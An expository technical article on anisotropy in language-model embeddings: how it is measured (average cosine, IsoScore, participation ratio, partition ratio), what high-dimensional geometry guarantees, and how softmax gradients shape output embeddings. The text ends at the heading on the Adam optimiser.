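# Anisotropy in language-model embedding spaces: why high dimension does not by itself spread vectors out

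## What it means for embeddings to be spread out, and how it is measured

A set of vectors is isotropic if the vectors are spread evenly across all directions, and anisotropic if they are not. In language-model research, these terms describe embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words and texts. Embeddings often point in similar directions even when the words or texts they represent are unrelated.

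A vector here is a list of numbers, its coordinates, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin of a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Its length ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The dot product u·v multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

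Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

### The vectors in a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores a learned vector called the token embedding, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. At every position in the text, each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, that also draws on the vectors at other positions. The word "bank" therefore has one token embedding but a different hidden state in every sentence that contains it. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the last hidden state with another learned vector for each vocabulary token, called the output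 embedding. The softmax function turns these dot products into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Some models use the same vectors for token and output embeddings, which is called tying the weights.

A text embedding is one vector for a whole sentence or document. It is usually the average of the hidden states of all the text's tokens, or just the last token's hidden state. Search, clustering and paraphrase detection all compare these vectors, and the standard measure is cosine similarity (Parupudi, 2026, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*).

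Claims about how spread out embeddings are need to specify which vectors they describe. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models under varied settings. The geometry of the output embeddings varied a great deal across models, while that of the last hidden states varied much less. They advise against treating the two as interchangeable.

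### Why high similarity is a puzzle

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 768, a common size for small models, the standard deviation is 0.036, so almost any two random vectors are close to perpendicular. Embeddings in trained models are often much less spread out. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured the cosine between randomly paired programs in three code models and got an average of at least 0.74 at every layer.

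A raw cosine therefore means little without a baseline. Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), imagines a word whose hidden states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. This would mean that context hardly changes the word's vector if randomly chosen words averaged 0, but if they averaged 0.99, the word's own hidden states would differ more from each other than those of random words do. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine between randomly chosen words before making comparisons.

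### Average cosine and the length of the mean

That random-pair average is the most common measure of anisotropy. For N vectors it is

A = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over pairs with i ≠ j

and dispersion is 1 − A. In practice researchers sample pairs instead of computing all of them. The sign convention varies too: some papers report one minus the absolute value of A, so that a high number means isotropy.

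Diera and colleagues also use a second measure, the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors:

R = ‖average of vᵢ‖ / average of ‖vᵢ‖

R is 1 if every vector points the same way and 0 if they cancel out. A nonzero mean vector is an offset shared by the whole set, so each vector is the mean plus its own deviation from it.

The two measures are nearly the same thing. To see this, scale every vector to length 1, writing uᵢ = vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖, and let m be the average of the uᵢ. The squared length of m is

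‖m‖² = m·m = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ

Each uᵢ·uⱼ is the cosine of one pair, so the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs, including the N pairs of a vector with itself, which each have a cosine of 1. Excluding these self-pairs gives A = (N‖m‖² − 1)/(N − 1), which differs from ‖m‖² by at most 0.0001 for 10,000 vectors.

The average cosine therefore depends only on ‖m‖, the length of the mean vector. It cannot fall noticeably below 0 for a large set, because a squared length cannot be negative. Two sets with the same ‖m‖ get the same score, however differently their members are spread around the mean. The average over random pairs is a global measure because it depends on the mean of the whole set. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) instead describes average cosine as a local measure of how well individual vectors separate, which is true only of the cosine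 of a single pair.

When all vectors have the same length, R equals ‖m‖ and A equals R squared. The code models come close to this relation. In CodeLlama, A ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 across layers and R from 0.85 to 0.99, so R squared ranges from about 0.72 to 0.98. When lengths vary, long vectors affect the mean used in R more than short ones do, so A can differ from R squared.

A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so we can also measure how much each coordinate contributes to it. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel define the contribution of coordinate k to a pair's cosine as the product of the two k-th entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, and average it over random pairs. By the same algebra as above, this average is the square of the k-th coordinate of m. A single coordinate with a large value shared across vectors can therefore account for most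 of A.

### Measures of how the variance is shared out

The other family of measures starts by subtracting the mean. The covariance matrix then describes how the cloud spreads around its centre. Its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are the variances along n perpendicular directions, the principal components of the cloud. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the cloud is equally wide in every direction, which is called covariance isotropy.

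The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into a count of directions:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) is exactly k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls PR a soft count, because adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by 1 but hardly changes PR. The paper cites earlier work finding that if PR is d, the d largest components typically hold 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. PR is one estimate of effective dimension. Another is the effective rank, which replaces the sum of squares with an entropy and gives more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues.

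Either count can be computed with or without centring the vectors first, and the choice changes what it measures. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres them so that its figures describe the shape of the spread; without centring, the mean direction dominates the spectrum. Kulkarni and colleagues define effective rank on the singular values of the uncentred output-embedding matrix, so an offset shared by all the vectors appears as one large singular value and lowers the rank. This may be part of why low effective rank tended to go with high average cosine in their 108 models, though they also found high-rank models with strongly aligned vectors.

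IsoScore is the best-known measure of covariance isotropy. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, build it in steps. They rotate the cloud onto its principal components and collect the n variances in one list. They rescale that list to length √n, which is the length of a list of n ones. Then they take the distance between the two lists and divide it by the largest value it can have, √(2(n − √n)). This gives the isotropy defect δ. The last steps convert δ into a fraction of dimensions in use and stretch the result to run from 0 to 1:

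IsoScore = ((n − δ²(n − √n))² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The formula looks forbidding, but most of it cancels. Expanding the squared distance gives 2n − 2√(n·PR), so the inner bracket n − δ²(n − √n) is just √(n·PR), and

IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(n − 1)

IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio. Parupudi computed both for 19 text encoders, with the participation ratio expressed as a fraction of the dimension, and the two values never differed by more than 0.002. Reporting that both measures agree therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting either one.

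### The partition-function ratio

An older measure belongs to neither family. Arora and colleagues, in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), modelled text as arising from a context vector c, with the probability of each word proportional to exp(c·v). The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the model needs the normalising sum, or partition function,

Z(c) = Σ exp(c·v)

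over all word vectors v. Their analysis shows that Z(c) is almost the same for every c if the word vectors are spread evenly. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, made this into a score:

I = min Z(c) / max Z(c), over all c of length 1

A value of 1 means that no direction stands out. They also showed what the score responds to, by expanding the exponential:

Z(c) = N + c·Σv + ½ Σ(c·v)² + …

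The second term is constant in c only if the mean is zero, and the third only if the spectrum is flat. The ratio I therefore combines the effects of a common offset and an uneven spread in one number. When Mu and Viswanath removed both the mean and a few dominant directions from two sets of word vectors, the ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe, but we can't tell from these figures how much each removal contributed.

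Nobody can search all directions c, so in practice the minimum and maximum are taken over a set of eigenvectors, which can make the estimated ratio too high. For a round Gaussian cloud with mean μ, the true ratio is exp(−2‖μ‖), with the extremes at the directions of μ and −μ. The eigenvectors of the uncentred matrix include only one of these directions, so the estimate is exp(−‖μ‖). *SemPA* (2026), which still uses the ratio for sentence embeddings, takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix instead, so its scores need not match those of Mu and Viswanath on the same vectors.

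### Two clouds

Two invented clouds, both with 768 coordinates, show how far the measures can disagree.

The first is a round cloud far from the origin. It has variance 1 in each of its 768 dimensions, and its centre lies three times as far from the origin as a typical point lies from the centre. The squared distance from the origin to the centre is then 9 × 768, and the squared distance from the centre to each point is about 768. The cosine between two random vectors in the cloud is therefore close to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, even though the cloud is spread evenly around its centre.

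The second is a needle centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 1,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 767. Most of its points lie almost exactly on one line, half on each side of the origin. Most pairs therefore have a cosine near 1 or −1, and the cosines average to 0.

| Measure | Round cloud, far from the origin | Needle, centred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine | 0.90 | 0 |
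| Length of mean / mean length | 0.95 | 0 |
| Participation ratio (maximum 768) | 768 | 1.002 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Partition ratio | about 0 | about 0 |
| Partition ratio, all vectors divided by 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

The needle is ideally spread out according to average cosine, and the round cloud is badly anisotropic. IsoScore gives the opposite result. According to the partition ratio, both clouds are anisotropic, but a change of units can make both count as isotropic, because the exponential makes the ratio depend on the absolute lengths of the vectors.

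Papers commonly describe anisotropy as a "narrow cone" or "a few directions", and each phrase fits one of these clouds. The round cloud is a narrow cone because all its points lie within a small range of angles as seen from the origin. Subtracting the mean removes the cone but doesn't change IsoScore. "A few directions" describes the needle, which extends both ways from the origin, so it isn't a cone, and subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged.

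Real encoders can have a high average cosine, a low IsoScore, or both. In Parupudi's comparison, GPT-2 has both, with an average cosine of 0.996 and an IsoScore of 0.002. E5-large, an encoder trained for search, has an average cosine of 0.696 and an IsoScore of 0.118, while Mistral-7B has 0.466 and 0.004. Mistral-7B is therefore more spread out than E5-large by average cosine but less spread out by IsoScore, on which E5-large scores about thirty times higher.

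### The tests behind IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues argue that only covariance isotropy should be called isotropy, and that earlier measures fail to capture it. They listed six requirements for a measure and tested IsoScore and four older measures on synthetic point clouds, most of them with 100,000 points. The older measures were average cosine, the partition ratio, intrinsic dimension (the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, estimated from distances between neighbouring points), and variance explained (the share of variance in the first k components, for a k chosen in advance).

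| Requirement | Test cloud | Measures that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the mean changes nothing | Round, 10 dimensions, each coordinate of the mean going from 0 to 20 | Average cosine, partition ratio |
| Rescaling the covariance changes nothing | Round, 5 dimensions, variance from 1 to 25 | Average cosine, partition ratio |
| The score falls as one variance grows | 10 dimensions, one variance going from 1 to 75 | Average cosine, intrinsic dimension, variance explained |
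| Rotation changes nothing | Tilted ellipse in 2 dimensions, turned by 120° and 240° | Partition ratio |
| The score rises in line with the number of dimensions in use | 25 dimensions, of which 1 to 25 have variance | All four |
| A small odd subgroup does not distort the score | A line of 1,000 points through a ball of up to 150,000 | Average cosine, variance explained |

IsoScore met all six, which partly follows from the formula above. The score depends only on the eigenvalue proportions, so shifting, rescaling or rotating the data does not change it. With k equal variances and the rest zero, it is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which increases linearly with k.

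The main text says the rescaling test used a zero mean, but the appendix gives a mean of 3 in every coordinate. With a zero mean, the average cosine would have stayed at 0 for every variance and passed, so its failure there repeats the failure in the first test. In the rotation test, the partition ratio was 0.445 for the original ellipse and 0.673 and 0.669 for the turned ones. But eigenvectors turn with the cloud, so the ratio should not change, and for this ellipse its theoretical value is exp(−0.4)/exp(0.4) = 0.449 at any angle. Reading the matrix of eigenvectors by rows instead of columns would give 0.449 for the original and 0.670 for both turned versions. These values are close to the reported figures, which suggests a slip in the computation rather than a defect in the measure.

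The first test holds up, as do the third and fifth, in which average cosine stays the same for centred clouds of any shape. Average cosine does not measure covariance isotropy. Whether that disqualifies it depends on the question. A common offset matters to someone who ranks documents by cosine, because it compresses all the scores into a narrow band, and IsoScore cannot detect that offset.

### How many vectors a measurement needs

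The two families also differ in how much data they need. Rudman and colleagues found contextual models to be far more isotropic by average cosine than earlier papers had reported. They suspected sampling noise, since they used 250,000 pairs and the earlier papers had used as few as 1,000. But noise can explain only a small gap, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03.

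Covariance-based measures need much more data, and small samples make embeddings look less spread out than they are. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) drew 250,000 points from a 768-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in the first four dimensions and 1 in the rest. The true IsoScore of this distribution is 0.86, but the estimates from small subsamples were far too low. When a sample has fewer points than dimensions, its covariance matrix has some zero eigenvalues, even if the population varies equally in every direction.

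According to Chun and colleagues, if P inputs and Q coordinates are sampled from a larger population, the expected value of 1/PR in the sample is approximately 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true PR), provided that P, Q and the true PR are all large and the vectors have similar lengths. Someone who has every coordinate of an embedding can drop the 1/Q term. The Gaussian above has a true PR of about 666, so 700 points should give about 341, roughly half, and coming within 1 per cent of the truth should take about 67,000 points. The sample underestimates PR most when the cloud is well spread. With 5,000 points, the sample size in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, a perfectly round cloud in 4,096 dimensions would have a measured IsoScore of about 0.55.

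Chun and colleagues remove the main source of bias in the participation ratio by estimating its numerator and denominator separately, averaging only over products of entries from different rows and columns. Rudman and Eickhoff needed a score for small batches that they could use as a training penalty, so they blend the covariance of each batch with one from a much larger sample. With 75,000 points in the larger sample, the score was stable even for batches of 700.

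Noise, by contrast, raises PR. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) represents each token by the average of its hidden states over a number of contexts. The estimation error in this average is roughly equal in all directions, so it adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue. The error grows with how much a token's hidden state varies between contexts, and that variance differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs of the same kind of model. Two runs could therefore differ in measured dimension only because hidden states vary more with context in one of them. The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing PR from the covariance between them, since the errors of the two halves are independent.

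## What geometry guarantees in high dimension, and what it does not

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular if they are drawn independently from a distribution that has mean zero and spreads over many directions. When these conditions hold, the number of dimensions determines how close to perpendicular the vectors are, but adding dimensions can't make up for a missing condition.

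### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Let u and v be independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume u lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of v, which averages 0 because v and −v are equally likely. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same expected value, which must be 1/d. The cosine therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. This is 0.036 at d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, and 0.025 at d = 1600, the width of the largest, GPT-2 XL.

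Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the whole distribution. The density of the cosine at z is proportional to

(1 − z²)^((d−3)/2)

For two independent, uniformly random directions in d dimensions, the probability density of their cosine t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. At d = 768 the exponent is 382.5, and nearly all cosines are close to 0. The chance that a pair has a cosine above 0.2 is about 1 in 90 million.

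The vectors' distribution need not be perfectly round. *Axis Tour* (2024), a paper on ordering the coordinates of word vectors, derives the same normal distribution with variance 1/d for vectors whose coordinates are independent and have mean zero, as long as no single coordinate dominates the dot product. One example is vectors whose coordinates are each set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss.

The average cosine between random directions is 0 for every dimension d, so by the usual measure they are as dispersed in a plane as in 1,600 dimensions. As d grows, individual cosines cluster more closely around 0.

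*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets the threshold for a significant cosine at three standard deviations, or 0.108 at d = 768. That is reasonable for one pair chosen in advance. But GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens forms 1.26 billion pairs, and over three million of them would pass the threshold by chance if the vectors were random. The threshold is also far too high for an average. Over 10,000 independent pairs, the standard error is 0.0004, so even an average of 0.01 would be strong evidence against random directions.

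The baseline also depends on width. A cosine of 0.05 is 1.4 standard deviations from zero at d = 768 but 4.5 at d = 8192, the width of Llama-65B. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) suggests that measures of anisotropy for such wide models should account for this. The paper also plots the 95th percentile of the cosine between random normal vectors against dimension. The average cosines of typical Transformers lie far above that curve.

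### Room for a whole vocabulary

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 embedding dimensions and about 65 times as many tokens in its vocabulary. At most 768 vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in that space, so one might suspect that crowding makes token embeddings point in similar directions.

They have plenty of room. For N random directions, Cai and colleagues show that the closest pair satisfies

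d·cos² ≈ 4 ln N − ln ln N

plus a random term of moderate size. For N = 50,257 the right-hand side is 43.3 − 2.4 = 40.9. Dividing by 768 and taking the square root gives a cosine of about 0.23. Including the random term lowers the median slightly, to 0.22. The closest of 1.26 billion pairs would therefore still be about 77 degrees apart. It would take more than 10²⁴ random directions before the closest pair was likely to reach a cosine of 0.5.

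A deliberate arrangement could do better than a random one, but there is a limit, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) describes the original use: designing signals for communication channels that interfere with one another as little as possible. The argument is short. Put the cosines of all N² pairs of unit vectors, including each vector with itself, into an N × N matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to N. Because the vectors have only d coordinates, at most d eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at N/d each, and this sum also equals the sum of all the squared cosines, which is therefore at least N²/d. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining pairs gives

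average of cos² ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1))

The largest cosine, ignoring sign, can't be smaller than the root of this average, so it is at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

which is 0.036 for 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions. When N is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes. Welch also derived a series of higher-order bounds, which *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) sets out, but the second-order bound says nothing here because it only becomes positive above 295,296 vectors.

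Random directions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0361, which is within 1 per cent of the minimum possible, 0.0358. The largest absolute cosine between any two of them is 0.22, well above the lower bound of 0.036. Reaching that bound would require every pair to have the same absolute cosine, and such an arrangement may not exist for a given N and d. But both 0.0361 and 0.22 are far below the average cosine of at least 0.74 that Diera and colleagues measured in code models, so lack of room can't explain averages that high.

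### A common offset

Now suppose each vector is the sum of the same nonzero offset μ and its own independent noise, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The noise has squared length about d, so if we write the offset's squared length as a·d, then a is roughly the ratio of the offset's squared length to the noise's.

The dot product of two such vectors has four parts. The offset with itself contributes a·d. The other three parts each involve at least one vector's noise, and they average to zero. Each vector has a squared length of about a·d + d. Hence

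expected cosine ≈ a·d / (a·d + d) = a / (a + 1)

and d cancels. If the offset is as long as the typical noise vector, a is 1 and the cosine is about 0.5, whether the model has 768 dimensions or 8,192.

Higher dimension even makes the similarity more uniform. With normally distributed noise and a = 1, individual cosines concentrate around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.024 at d = 768 and 0.017 at d = 1600. The same effect concentrates the cosines between random directions around 0.

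*MoETTA* (2025), a paper on adapting models to shifted data, proves the case a = 1. The proof starts with three independent normal vectors with the same variance and subtracts the third from each of the other two. The expected cosine between the two differences tends to 1/2 as d grows, whatever the variance. Comparing changes from a shared starting point can therefore mislead, since two unrelated endpoints can give a cosine of 0.5 simply because the same vector was subtracted from both.

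Coordinates that can't be negative automatically have an offset, even without a separate process that adds something to every vector. If every coordinate of every vector is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/12, so a is 3 and the expected cosine is about 0.75 despite the independence. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that the mean cosine also settles at a clearly positive value as the dimension grows with Poisson, beta and lognormal distributions. After standardising the coordinates, which removes their means, the cosines gather around zero.

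The paper describes this as a trade-off, because cosines that all lie near zero become hard to tell apart. That is true for unrelated vectors, but embeddings of related texts are not independent, and a narrower spread of cosines between random vectors makes their relation easier to detect. For example, a cosine of 0.3 lies about 8 standard deviations above the random baseline at d = 768 and about 12 at d = 1600.

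Cai and colleagues saw the same effect while testing whether data are evenly spread around the origin. Their test rejects even spread when the closest pair is too close. At a significance level of 5 per cent, it rejected even spread for data drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in 20 per cent of simulations in two dimensions and 90 per cent in five. For data drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which have no offset, the rate rose only from 5 to 7 per cent.

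Solving the formula for a gives a = A/(1 − A), where A is the average cosine. An average cosine of 0.74 therefore corresponds to a = 2.8, or an offset about 1.7 times as long as the typical noise vector. Much of an offset's length can come from a single coordinate. In GPT-2's hidden states, Rudman and colleagues found mean-vector entries ranging from −32.36 to 198.19. The largest entry alone contributes as much squared length as an offset of about 7 in each of 768 coordinates.

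### Variation in only a few directions

Vectors with mean zero can also fail to be nearly perpendicular. Suppose they have 768 coordinates but vary only within a k-dimensional subspace, equally in all k directions. The earlier argument applies within the subspace, so the cosine between two of them has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√k. For k = 10, the standard deviation is 0.32, and adding coordinates that don't vary does not change it.

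| Vectors | Average cosine | Standard deviation, d = 768 | Standard deviation, d = 1600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean zero, equal variance in all directions | 0 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Equal variance, plus an offset with a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Mean zero, equal variance in 10 directions only | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

An offset raises the average cosine between vectors. Confining the vectors to a few directions leaves the average at zero but spreads the cosines more widely around it, as with the needle described earlier.

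Real covariance spectra rarely stop dead after k directions. With unequal variances λᵢ, the squared dot product of two independent zero-mean vectors averages Σλᵢ², and each squared length averages Σλᵢ. If no few directions dominate, the variance of the cosine is then approximately

Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)²

which is one divided by the participation ratio. The standard deviation is about 1/√PR, and equals 1/√d only if the variances are all equal. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, likewise found that for centred data the variance of the cosine is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

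Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, give two conditions for zero-mean vectors to become perpendicular as d grows. The ratio above must go to zero, which means that the participation ratio grows without limit, and the coordinates, once rotated and rescaled to equal variance, must not depend on each other too strongly. The first condition is mild, but several ordinary-looking spectra violate it.

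The participation ratio can stay bounded as the dimension d grows. This happens when the variances decay exponentially. If each variance is the previous one divided by 1.1, the ratio never exceeds 21. It also happens when one direction's variance grows in proportion to d while the others stay at 1. If that variance equals d, the ratio is about 4 for large d.

Spectra that fall as a power of the rank, λᵢ = i^(−β), satisfy the condition only if β is at most 1. Even at β = 1, more than doubling the dimension from d = 768 to d = 1600 raises the participation ratio only from about 32 to 38, a gain of six or seven effective directions. At β = 2, the ratio is near 2.5 for both widths.

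Unequal vector lengths are less of a problem. Jung and Marron give an example, due to John Kent, in which each vector is drawn from a spherical normal distribution and then stretched by a fixed factor if a coin lands heads. The vectors no longer have nearly equal lengths, so the standard high-dimensional result that points are roughly equidistant no longer holds. But stretching a vector doesn't change its direction, so the cosines are as close to zero as before.

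### Making a vector wider

In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that hidden states align less in larger models, and propose a training penalty to spread them out in smaller ones. Larger models are usually wider too, so in an appendix they examine how much of the difference width alone could explain. They consider two idealised ways of adding dimensions to a pair of vectors x and y, without suggesting that training does either.

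One way to add dimensions without changing the cosine between two vectors is to repeat their coordinates. If x becomes (x, x) and y becomes (y, y), their dot product doubles and each length grows by a factor of √2, so the product of the lengths also doubles and the cosine stays the same. This works for any whole number of copies. Liu and colleagues use it for the step from GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, to GPT-2 XL, with 1,600, but two copies give only 1,536 dimensions and no whole number of copies gives exactly 1,600. The repeated vectors still vary in at most 768 directions.

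The second way to add dimensions is to pad each vector with independent random numbers. The added coordinates contribute nothing to the dot product on average, but they make both vectors longer, so the expected cosine moves towards zero. Liu and colleagues calculate that going from 768 to 1,600 dimensions shrinks the expected cosine to between 1/833 and 1/832 of its original value.

That large reduction occurs because the added coordinates are typically much larger than the original ones. The original vectors x and y are assumed to have length 1, so the mean square of their 768 coordinates is 1/768. Each of the 832 added coordinates has variance 1, which is 768 times as large. The squared length of a padded vector is therefore about 1 + 832 = 833, and noise accounts for 99.9 per cent of it.

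If the added coordinates have the same scale as the old ones, the original vector supplies 768 parts of the squared length out of 1,600, and the factor is

768/1600 = 0.48

A pair with a cosine of 0.9 would then fall to about 0.43, not to 0.001.

Both calculations use the average length of the padding, whereas the actual length varies from draw to draw. If m is the number of added coordinates, the padding's squared length U follows a chi-squared distribution with mean m. The exact expected cosine is the old one times α(‖x‖)·α(‖y‖), where

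α(r) = E[r / √(r² + U)]

The function inside the expectation is convex in U, so Jensen's inequality gives α(r) > r/√(r² + m). For a pair with a positive cosine, the factors 1/833 and 0.48 are therefore lower bounds on what remains.

The upper bound in the appendix is wrong. Its proof replaces U with m − 1, assuming that U never falls below that value, but a chi-squared variable with mean 832 is below 831 almost half the time. For unit vectors, the true factor is about 1/831.5, just outside the range that Liu and colleagues give. The numerical effect is tiny, and the choice of scale matters far more.

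Both constructions are special cases of a simple rule. Let c be the cosine of two vectors on their original coordinates, c′ their cosine on the added coordinates, and w the share of squared length in the added part, assuming it is the same for both vectors. The cosine of the full vectors is

(1 − w)·c + w·c′

Geometry doesn't determine c′, which depends on what the added coordinates contain. Repeating the old coordinates makes c′ equal to c, while padding with independent zero-mean noise makes it zero on average. If the added coordinates have their own offset, c′ is positive, and if that offset is as large relative to their noise as the old one was, widening leaves the similarity unchanged. Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that dimension alone does not ensure well-dispersed representations. This fits the rule, because padding with independent noise assumes that the new coordinates add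 no similarity.

Models usually start training with token embeddings drawn independently from a zero-mean distribution, so the guarantee of near-orthogonality applies to them at that point. The hidden states of a single text are never independent, because each layer computes them partly from the vectors at other positions. Training can also shift the mean of the token embeddings away from zero. If it adds the same vector to all of them, their average cosine reaches about 0.5 when that vector is as long as a typical initial embedding, whether the embeddings have 768 dimensions or 8,192.

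## Causes in the output layer: rare tokens, softmax gradients and the Adam optimiser

A language model's output embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another at the start of training, but by the end they usually share a large offset. Much of that offset comes from the softmax gradients and from how Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales them.

### The gradient for each output embedding

Let h be the last hidden state at some position, eᵢ the output embedding of token i, and t the token that actually comes next, the target. A token's logit is the dot product lᵢ = eᵢ·h, and its softmax probability is

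pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Training lowers the loss −log pₜ, which equals −lₜ + log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ). If lᵢ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate pᵢ, and the first term falls at the rate 1 if i is the target and otherwise stays the same. The logit lᵢ itself changes with eᵢ at the rate h, so the gradient is

∂loss/∂eᵢ = −(δᵢ − pᵢ) h

where δᵢ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves each embedding against its gradient. The target's embedding moves towards h, and every other embedding moves away from h in proportion to its own probability.

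An early explanation of anisotropy rests on this asymmetry. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a Transformer with tied weights to translate English into German and found that almost all pairs of its token embeddings had a positive cosine. Even a word as common as "is" makes up only about 1 per cent of the text, so at nearly every position a given word is not the target and the gradient pushes its embedding away from the hidden state. If the hidden states have a direction in common, most embeddings move the opposite way and cluster there. Gao and colleagues called this representation degeneration. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, in *Too Much in Common* (2021), called it the common enemy effect, and found that the embeddings were spread almost evenly around their shifted mean.

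Gao and colleagues proved that, with all other parameters held fixed, training can push the embedding of a word that never occurs in the training text towards infinity. Such a word only adds to the denominator of the softmax, so the loss falls whenever the embedding's dot product with a hidden state becomes more negative. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving the embedding along v always lowers the loss at every position, so no finite embedding minimises it. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states, with non-negative weights, equals zero.

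Layer normalisation, a standard component of Transformers, usually guarantees this condition. It rescales each hidden state so that its coordinates xₖ sum to zero, and then outputs hₖ = gₖxₖ + bₖ with learned gains gₖ and shifts bₖ. Every output therefore satisfies Σ hₖ/gₖ = c, where c is the constant Σ bₖ/gₖ. The vector with coordinates −c/gₖ then has the dot product −c² with every hidden state, which is negative unless c = 0. A normalisation layer without learned shifts has c = 0, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't quantify the push along v.

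Gao and colleagues bounded how far a rare word's best embedding can be from the one it would have if the word never occurred. This limit shrinks as the word gets rarer, and because two rare words are absent from nearly the same text, their best embeddings lie close together. The bound requires the loss to curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. The plain loss doesn't do this when the best embedding is infinitely far away, but adding a penalty on large weights would fix the problem.

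### Why plain gradient descent cannot move the mean

The common enemy account leaves out the size of the pushes. A rare token usually has a tiny pᵢ, so each push on it is tiny, while the target's embedding is moved one large step the other way. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, pointed out that these steps cancel exactly, because the δᵢ and the pᵢ each sum to 1 over the vocabulary and the gradients therefore sum to zero.

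Suppose, for example, that a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that A is the target. The table gives each update in units of the learning rate. The last two columns show what happens if the optimiser multiplies B's steps by five and C's by ten.

| Token | Probability | Gradient | Plain update | Scale | Scaled update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
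| A (target) | 0.5 | −0.5h | +0.5h | 1 | +0.5h |
| B | 0.3 | +0.3h | −0.3h | 5 | −1.5h |
| C | 0.2 | +0.2h | −0.2h | 10 | −2.0h |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | | −3.0h |

Plain gradient descent moves the three embeddings but leaves their mean unchanged. This holds at every step, whatever the hidden state or target token, so the mean output embedding keeps its initial value throughout training. Adding momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average of past gradients, doesn't change this, because the gradients sum to zero across the embeddings at every step and so their running averages do too.

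Conserving the mean of the raw vectors rules out a common offset but not a high average cosine. Average cosine depends on the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. For example, nine vectors equal to −h and one equal to 9h have a mean of zero but an average cosine of 0.6. Plain gradient descent could in principle produce such an arrangement, with many short embeddings of rare tokens on one side and a few long embeddings on the other.

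### What Adam changes

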